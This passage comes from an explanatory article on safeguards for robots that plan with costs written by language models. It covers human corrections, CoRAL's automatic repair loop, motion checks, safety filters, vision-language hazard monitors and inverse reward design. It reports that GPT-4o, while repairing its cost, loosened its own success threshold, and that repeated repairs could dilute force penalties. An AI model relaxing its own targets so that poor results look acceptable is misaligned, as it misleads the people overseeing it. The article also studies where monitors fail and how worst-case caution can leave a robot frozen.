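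The benefit was smallest in the plate and sponge tasks, which already had the lowest rates of collision failure without constraints. In the steak task, two arms carry a pan by its handles, and the model wrote a constraint that keeps the distance between the grippers constant. A constraint can therefore specify part of the task as well as what to avoid. The collision figures count only runs that failed because of a collision, so they omit runs that bumped something and still succeeded.

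A hard constraint enforces only the condition that the model wrote. One published example tells the gripper to avoid a red cube, with this constraint:

$$\lVert x_{\text{gripper}} - x_{\text{red}} \rVert \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the cube's side length. For a 4-centimetre cube, the gripper's reference point must stay at least 2 centimetres from the cube's center. But the corners are about 3.5 centimetres from the center, so even a single point could pass through one. If the gripper is carrying another 4-centimetre cube, the two centers must be at least 4 centimetres apart for the cubes to pass side by side, but the constraint allows half that distance. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that nothing verifies the constraints the model writes.

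The planner also represents the robot as a point that can move and rotate about a vertical axis:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t\,\Delta t$$

where $u_t$ is the gripper's velocity. The point has no forearm, elbow or joints. If the gripper reaches around a vase, the elbow can sweep the vase off the table while the plan satisfies every constraint. The plan can also call for a position that the arm can reach only by pressing a joint against its stop. A lower-level controller works out how to move the real arm, but by then the planner has already chosen the path.

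The other gap is in how NARRATE decides that a step is over. It moves on when the value $J$ of its current objective is low enough, when $J$ has stopped falling, or when time runs out. Suppose the gripper is carrying a cup to a shelf and jams against the edge. $J$ stops falling, so NARRATE could go on to the next step and open the gripper. A separate test of whether the cup was on the shelf would prevent this, but NARRATE uses the objective itself to judge progress.

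On a physical arm, NARRATE succeeded in 32 of 40 runs. Collisions caused 3 of the 10 stacking runs to fail, compared with 2 percent in simulation. The researchers describe the collisions as often mild and blame the camera system, which could misplace a cube by about a centimetre. A constraint that makes no allowance for the gripper's width also leaves no margin for this error.

### Corrections from a person

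A person watching the robot can notice mistakes that no formula was written to catch. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the planner failed to reach its goal in 6.4 percent of simulated cases, usually because moving straight toward the goal led it into a dead end. One sentence from a person fixed 81 percent of those failures, and a second raised this to 93 percent. People can also step in before anything goes wrong. In one demonstration, a robot arm passed dangerously close to glass containers, but kept a safe distance after a person gave it a different route.

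*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) studied correction on a larger scale, with 35 non-engineers teaching 78 tasks to five kinds of robot. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the reward code, and the planner from Language to Rewards turned it into motion. Each person watched a simulated robot and typed what was wrong, without looking at the code, for up to seven rounds.

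The researchers then trained the model on 299 successful conversations. The trained model simulates eight ways the rest of the conversation could go and gives the reply that starts the shortest successful one. The table shows the results on tasks not in the training data.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first reply | 17.5% | 34.8% |
| Success after one or more corrections | 21.9% | 31.5% |
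| Total success | 39.4% | 66.3% |
| Later replies that users rated as good | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Corrections accounted for about half of all successes, so they clearly help. Users were supposed to rate a reply as good if the robot responded correctly to their latest feedback, even if the task wasn't finished. But the last row shows that even after training, nearly three quarters of the later replies weren't rated good. Unsuccessful conversations count more heavily in this figure because they last longer, but it still suggests that telling a robot to push less hard is an unreliable way to make it do so. The person also needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the language model.

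Human supervision also depends on reaction time. A round of feedback took a median of 56 seconds, mostly because the person was watching the simulation, where a mistake does no damage. On a physical robot, a person has to react during the motion. If it takes half a second to notice a problem and press the button, a hand moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in that time. The fastest reach in the earlier example, which peaks at 2 metres per second, would already be over. A speed limit therefore gives the person more time to react, as well as reducing the force of an impact.

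Some flaws stay hidden even when the robot moves slowly. A person can see that the robot has chosen the wrong drawer but usually can't see the load on a joint stop or how hard the gripper is squeezing. The users in the study judged whether the robot had completed the task, so their success labels don't show whether it had done so gently.

Liang and colleagues also ran the written rewards directly on physical robots. Across eight tasks, the average success rate was 54 percent with the original model and 75 percent with the trained one. Their four-legged robot needed faster feedback than the planner could provide, so they trained a policy in advance that takes the reward terms as input. Engineers could test a policy like this over a range of reward settings before anyone gives it an instruction, which would provide some of the review that an online optimizer lacks.

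### Automatic repair after failure

CoRAL can repair a cost without a person by having GPT-4o rewrite it after repeated failures. When Cicek and colleagues switched off this repair loop, successes fell from 7 to 2 out of 10 at flipping a box against a wall, from 10 to 3 at picking and placing in clutter, and from 5 to 0 on the cutting-board task. If the loop had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one on the wall flip would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. But the drop across all six tasks, from 50 to 25 out of 60, is too large to dismiss as chance.

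Not all of this improvement came from better costs. Switching off the loop also stopped the model from correcting its estimates of mass and friction, and the researchers attribute the cutting-board failures to a wrong friction estimate. They did not test the system with only cost rewriting switched off.

As described earlier, a rough attempt that succeeds triggers no repair, and the repair prompt contains no forces.

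In the published log of the wall-flip repair, GPT-4o increased the penalty for a wrong angle and the rewards for touching the wall and raising the box, in line with its diagnosis. It also adjusted the distance penalties and loosened the threshold at which the box's orientation earns a reward.

Each change is a reasonable response to a box that won't flip, but none of them limits force or speed. A stronger contact reward pushes the optimizer further toward keeping the box against the wall, and a reward that only registers contact is the same for a light touch and a hard shove. The looser threshold gives the orientation reward for a less accurate flip. GPT-4o's output justified this by saying that some tolerance could help the box settle. That may be true, but a model that both writes the target and relaxes it could also make a poor result look acceptable.

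Repeated repairs could weaken the restraints in the first cost. CoRAL's adaptive temperature cancels the overall scale of the cost, so only the ratios between terms matter. If three repairs in a row each double all the task terms, an unchanged force penalty ends up with an eighth of its original weight relative to them. The repair prompt gives the model "full freedom to compute any cost that helps" the task and contains no instruction to preserve existing penalties.

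A broader trigger for repairs would catch more bad costs. CoRAL's physical arm already measures force, so the system could call for a repair whenever the force passed a limit, even if the task succeeded. It could also include the peak force in the prompt. Cicek and colleagues don't describe doing either of these.

### Checking each motion by a separate standard

Other safeguards check the motion without using the written cost, so they are more independent of that cost than the rollouts, which the planner ranks by it.

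*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that checks a complete motion before the arm starts. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, chooses from a short list of actions, such as picking up or pouring, instead of writing a cost. The software rejects any action that refers to a missing object or exceeds a preset limit on tilt. A motion planner then produces the whole path. The software replays the path in a 3D model of the scene and sends it to the robot only if it is continuous, reachable and free of collisions.

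On a physical arm, the system succeeded in an average of 72.5 percent of trials across four pouring tasks, with ten trials per task. When Hong and colleagues stopped it from retrying after a failure, the average fell to 25 percent. Many first attempts had failed for temporary reasons, such as a grasp that the arm couldn't reach or a path with too little clearance. A robot with such checks therefore often has to plan again, and if a designer adds a strict check without a way to recover, the robot may seldom finish anything.

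The researchers never removed the check itself, so their results don't show how many collisions it prevented. In a separate test with fruit, one collision happened despite the check. The camera system had wrongly estimated the position of an object near the edge of its view, so a path that was clear in the model was blocked on the table. The check also doesn't model how liquids or grains move, and it stops running once the motion begins.

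An MPC robot is also harder to check because it has no complete path to approve in advance. CoRAL's planner replaces its plan ten times a second, so a check would have to examine each short plan within a tenth of a second and confirm that the robot could stop safely at the end of that plan.

A safety filter works in roughly this way. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes one for robot navigation that can handle constraints given in ordinary language. A separate planner proposes a command without considering safety. The filter simulates what would follow and measures the safety margin $m$, for example the distance to the nearest forbidden area, at every step up to the horizon $H$. In its least restrictive version, it lets the command through if

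$$\min_{0 \le t \le H} m(x_t) > \epsilon$$

and otherwise substitutes the safest sequence it has found among many random samples. Another version blends the two commands so that the robot departs from its original plan as little as possible.

This test differs from a soft penalty because it takes the minimum. Suppose an arm passes a vase with clearances of 30, 12, 1, 15 and 30 centimetres at successive steps. The average is almost 18 centimetres, which looks comfortable. But the minimum is 1 centimetre, so a filter with a threshold of 5 centimetres blocks the motion, however much progress it would make on the task.

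The filter needs to look only a short way ahead because, according to the paper, a navigating robot "can always stop within a few steps". A slow-moving robot arm can usually do the same. A humanoid in mid-stride can't, so its filter would have to look far enough ahead to find a safe way to finish the stride.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) measured the drawbacks of such caution on simulated arms. They trained a filter to estimate how close the robot will come to violating a stated constraint, such as "avoid the milk box", if it takes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as possible. If that is too close, the filter looks for a similar action that it rates as safe. The table gives results over 50 scenes for each task.

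| | Grab: success | Grab: collisions | Wipe: success | Wipe: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| Filter, given true positions | 60% | 46% | 9% | 48% |
| Filter, using cameras | 40% | 46% | 6% | 72% |

In the wiping task, where success is the share of dirt removed, the filter kept the robot from removing most of the dirt, and nearly half the runs still ended in a collision. The filter seems to have worked better in the grabbing task, but the published rates don't show whether it increased the share of runs that succeeded without a collision. Without the filter, that share was 24 percent, since every run succeeded and 76 percent collided. With the filter and true positions, it could be anywhere from 14 to 54 percent, depending on how many successful runs also avoided collisions.

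The filter did respond to the words it received. In a separate grabbing test, the robot touched the object it had been told to avoid in 26 percent of runs and an unmentioned object in 74 percent. This is the intended behavior, but it means someone has to name the hazard. If the same language model writes both the cost and the list of things to avoid, it may leave the same hazard out of both. With objects that had not appeared in training, collisions rose from 26 to 52 percent.

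A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, could in principle watch for dangers and report violations. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on 250 images that showed a violation and 250 that didn't. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56.4 percent of the violations and 95.2 percent of the safe images. If only one image in a hundred showed a violation, about one in nine of its alarms would be real. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6 percent of the violations but also flagged 64 percent of the safe images, and a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little done. Newer models may do better.

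### Treating the written cost as evidence

A planner can also be cautious about the cost itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. A designer chooses a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, so another reward that produces the same behavior in those situations could equally well be what they meant, even if it produces different behavior elsewhere.

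In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer's test world has no lava, so the reward doesn't mention it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava in a new world. But a reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior in the test world, so the robot can't rule out that the designer wants it to avoid lava.

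The method expresses this as a probability. If the designer's true weights are $w^*$, the chance that they would write the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ describes the average behavior that the written reward produces in the test world, such as the time spent on grass. The number $\beta$ expresses how careful the designer is assumed to be. Working backward from the written weights gives a range of plausible true ones. The robot then chooses the path that does best under the worst of these. In simulated grid worlds, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, although the advantage shrank when a classifier labeled the terrain first and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

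The vase example shows why the robot has to consider the worst case and not just the average. The written cost has no contact term, so the straight path has a cost of 10 even though it touches the vase for three steps, while the detour has a cost of 16. Suppose contact penalties of 0, 1 and 4 per step are equally plausible.

| | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
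| Straight path | 10 | 13 | 22 | 15 | 22 |
| Detour | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Planning by the average sends the arm through the vase. Planning for the worst case sends it around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". An arm that couldn't tell whether its owner minded it brushing against a curtain would go around the curtain, and if there were no way around, it might not move at all.

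The comparison also needs a common reference point. If one plausible cost is 100 higher than the others for every motion, it is always the worst case, and the others don't affect the plan. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline as one way to plan cautiously. If the baseline is staying still, the robot tends to stay put when the plausible rewards disagree strongly. In the lava tests, comparing each path with typical behavior in the test world worked best.

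Nobody appears to have tried this method on a cost that a language model wrote for an online optimizer. It fits that case imperfectly because it assumes that the author chose a reward that works well in some known setting. An expert who tunes a cost in simulation meets that assumption, but a language model writing a first draft hasn't tested the cost anywhere. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a bottleneck.

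A simpler version might be practical, in which the language model writes ten costs for the same instruction and the planner judges each rollout by whichever cost gives it the worst score. The simulation, usually the slow part, would run only once per rollout. If the costs scored touching the vase differently, the robot could ask the owner instead of freezing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important, and the system built by Hong and colleagues already asks which cup the user means when two match the description. But if all ten costs left out force, none would penalize slamming the cup onto the shelf, and the robot would have no reason to ask.
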